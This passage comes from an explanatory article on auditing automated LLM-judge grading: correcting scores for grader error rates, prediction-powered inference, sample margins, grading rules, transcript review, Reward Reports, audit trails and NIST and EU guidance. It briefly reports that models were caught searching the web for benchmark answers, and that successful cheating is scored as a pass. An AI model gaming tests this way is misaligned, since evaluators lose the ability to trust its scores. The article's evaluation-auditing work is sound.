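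A panel of other models can't replace people here, because models often share mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three tests of everyday inference. Across the tests, there were 50 items where all 32 models disagreed with the human label. Some of those items may be ambiguous, but an auditor can't identify which ones from the panel's answers alone.

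### Correcting the result

With an observed pass rate of 70%, 15% false accepts and 5% false rejects, the correction from the first section gives

q = (p − a)/(1 − a − b) = (0.70 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = 0.55/0.80 ≈ 69%

For the 1,000 audited outputs, the formula only confirms the count. It is more useful for new outputs that nobody has regraded. If a later version of the system scores 50% and the grader's error rates haven't changed, the system's true rate is 0.35/0.80, or about 44%. The correction was small at 70% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The grader still got 81 of the 1,000 verdicts wrong, which matters to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example as rewards.

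The correction can also reverse a comparison, for example when system B scores slightly higher than system A but writes the kind of polished wrong answer that the grader often passes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 70% | 72% |
| False-accept rate | 15% | 30% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 68.8% | 64.6% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 68.8% | 71.3% |

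The last row shows why an auditor can't safely apply the error rates measured on one system to all the others. Lee and colleagues showed that an auditor can reuse these rates if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition with two judges and two small models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Fiedler measured 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge.

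In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also did much worse on Gemma 3's answers, so judges favouring their own model family probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Applying the same correction to both models then produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Even in mathematics, where the judges were more consistent, Mistral Large's raw scores put two nearly equal models 4.6 points apart.

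Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − a − b separately for each system before sharing any correction. These measurements require some of the labour that sharing was supposed to save.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human verdicts. In its simplest form,

estimated true rate = people's pass rate on the sample + (grader's pass rate on all outputs − grader's pass rate on the sample)

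If people pass 66% of a random sample, and the grader passes 67% of the sample and 70% of all outputs, the estimate is 66 + (70 − 67) = 69%. The difference between the grader's two pass rates adjusts for a sample that happened to be slightly harder than the rest. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method performed better than the shared correction when the grader was poor. However, people must regrade outputs from every system, and Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if the regraded outputs differ in kind from the others.

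Either method is usually better than none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ran significance tests on uncorrected scores from biased judges, and the tests found differences between equally good systems far too often. Prediction-powered corrections kept the false alarm rate at its intended level.

### How far the sample reaches

System A's corrected lead over system B is about 4 points. If reviewers regrade 150 passes and 150 failures from each system, the 95% margin on that lead is about 6 points either way, so the audit can't establish that A is better. It does show that B's two-point lead in the raw scores is no reason to buy B. Regrading all 2,000 outputs would narrow the margin only to about 4 points, because 1,000 questions per system is a limited sample. Giving both systems the same questions and comparing them question by question usually narrows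 the margin.

When people measured the error rates on a separate set of outputs, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + q² b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

where n is the number of outputs the grader scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people regraded. With system A's figures, a random 200 regraded outputs and 1,000 new ones, the margin is 5.9 points. Having the grader score 10,000 new outputs reduces it to 4.8. If people instead regraded 200 of the new outputs and ignored the grader completely, the margin would be 6.4, so the first thousand automatic verdicts add surprisingly little.

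Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 regraded outputs give an interval less than 10 points wide. That case is unusually favourable. The observed score and the false-accept rate are both 30%, so the estimated true rate is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. With the same error rates and an observed score of 50%, an interval that narrow requires nearly 900 regraded outputs.

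Rare outcomes need even more care. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. If it had labelled 5% of all pairs similar, correcting for these error rates would lower the figure to 2.2%, so most of the apparent matches would be mistakes. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a wrong-match rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. At 1%, the corrected figure would be 4.6%, and above 5% it would be negative. To account for this uncertainty, the study recalculated its results 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates. It also resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from one paper aren't independent.

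A small audit can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. In *KnowVis* (2026), people corrected a judge's errors on 50 images from five image generators, and only two adjacent generators swapped places in the ranking. With about ten images per generator, changing one verdict moves a generator's score by about ten points. *KnowVis* rightly warns against extending the result to the full benchmark.

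### Other rules, transcripts and outcomes

The corrected score still depends on the rules the reviewers applied. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 outputs were timeouts, which the reviewers counted as failures. Leaving them out raises the score from 68.7% to 71.6%. If the reviewers had instead kept the timeouts and rejected 25 correct answers that were barely readable, the score would have been 66.2%. Each of these rules is defensible, so the auditor should report a range of 66% to 72% and say whether the ranking of the systems changes within it. The auditor should list the alternative rules before anyone sees the results, because afterward it would be easy to leave out the ones that give inconvenient scores.

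Rules that look trivial belong on the list too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed only the order of the criteria in a rubric and found that a different answer came first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even the least biased judge was affected on at least 21%.

Next, the auditor should read transcripts, the full records of what the system did. The International Network advises evaluators to keep both the system's transcripts and the judge's, along with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the code. It suggests concentrating on failed and odd runs, which is a good way to find formatting errors and accidental refusals. The auditor should also read ordinary passes, because a run that cheats successfully is scored as a pass. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks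 lowered performance by about 15%.

If the team repairs the grader after reading these records, it needs to measure the new error rates on fresh outputs. The grader will look too accurate on the old sample, since the repairs were made to fit it. For the same reason, the International Network recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one part of the data and reporting results only from another.

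The auditor can then compare the score with something outside the test, as METR did when it asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed. A company with a support chatbot could check whether fewer customers write in again within a week when they use versions with higher scores. This measure is also flawed, because some customers give up instead of writing again. But if the score rises by ten points and repeat contacts stay the same, the company has a reason to examine both measures more closely.

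Finally, the audit needs an expiry date. Six months would be a sensible limit for a coding benchmark, given that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months. The team should repeat the audit sooner if there is a new grader, a very different kind of system, or scores near the maximum. If the score is a training reward, the team should regrade fresh outputs throughout the run.

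### What each kind of document makes visible

An audit helps outsiders only if they can see it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document called a Reward Report for systems that learn from rewards. It records what the system optimises, which other metrics its designers considered, what information the system can use, and why the designers thought these choices appropriate. It also states when they will revise the report, for example after the system behaves unexpectedly in use. If a video app were trained to maximise viewing time, a Reward Report would let readers object to that choice before the app had changed anyone's habits.

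Gilbert and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to audit such choices and citizens to be able to contest them in court. Members of the group later published sample Reward Reports, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Of the documents discussed here, only Reward Reports are mainly about the reasons for a reward. But a company can explain its reasons well and still use a grader that passes a third of all bad answers.

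*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) focuses on the evidence behind a published score and proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would document how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than others, it would also give a separate score for the cleaner ones. For example, if a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 that an audit found to be broken, it scores 80% overall and 91% on the other 418. The 20 passes on broken tasks are a hint that the system may have seen the answers.

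Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders know least about. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI's public audits are more informative, but Ganhotra points out that they also lacked labels for the individual tasks. Without those labels, other researchers can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.

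Official guidance covers more of the testing process and leaves more to the evaluator's discretion. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network's guidance builds on it, and its advice on defining the target closely follows Bean and colleagues' checklist.

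| Document | What it makes visible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Report | The goal of training, the reasons for it, and when the designers will reconsider | How often the grader is wrong |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Faults in the benchmark, leaks, and the score on cleaner tasks | Why a developer trained on a particular reward |
| NIST's AI 800-2 | How an evaluator chose, ran and analysed a benchmark | Other kinds of evaluation |
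| International Network's guidance | Settings, records and the human check of the grader | How to interpret the results |

NIST has published several related drafts. AI 800-3 applies a statistical model to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. This method often estimates uncertainty more precisely than the usual ones. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organisations building their own assessments. The newest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much better people can do something with a system than without it.

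The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which wrote AI 800-2, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in early November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, but the uplift draft appeared about two weeks later. Evaluators still probably shouldn't count on steady guidance from one small office.

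### Legal duties

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but European law makes some documentation compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers their testing and its results. It must also describe the key design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for, which is close to the core of a Reward Report. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also document their evaluation criteria and metrics. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

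Authorities can demand this documentation, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish it. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Both laws apply to companies that develop models, so someone who only builds a benchmark has no comparable duty under either, even if many companies quote its scores.

### Cost, secrecy and the auditors' own choices

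Audits can be expensive. Regrading 300 short answers at three minutes each takes 15 hours, which most companies can manage. Regrading 300 research proofs at the rate of First Proof's referees would take 450 expert-days, which is out of reach for almost everyone. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. Checking outputs of known quality and regrading 50 randomly chosen passes seems a reasonable minimum. If all 50 are good, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of all passes are bad.

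An auditor can publish a test's error rates, grading rules and range of scores without publishing the questions, which would spoil them because later models may train on them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, and an independent auditor could inspect such data under a confidentiality agreement. A test builder can also release a random half of the questions and keep the rest private. If a new model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those questions. Outsiders will still find fewer errors in a private test, so the builder should release questions once they are no longer in use.

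Auditors also make choices of their own, and their mistakes can distort an audit more than one might expect. Suppose a perfect grader passes 690 good outputs and rejects 310 bad ones, and a reviewer mislabels 5% of each group. The reviewer calls about 34 good outputs bad, and these look like false accepts because the grader passed them. The reviewer also correctly labels about 295 outputs as bad, so the grader's false-accept rate appears to be 34 out of 329, or about 10%.

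Two reviewers would catch most of these mistakes if they worked independently and settled their disagreements before seeing the grader's verdicts. They will still disagree about some outputs because the definition of a good answer is unclear. The auditor should count those outputs separately and report the score with and without them.
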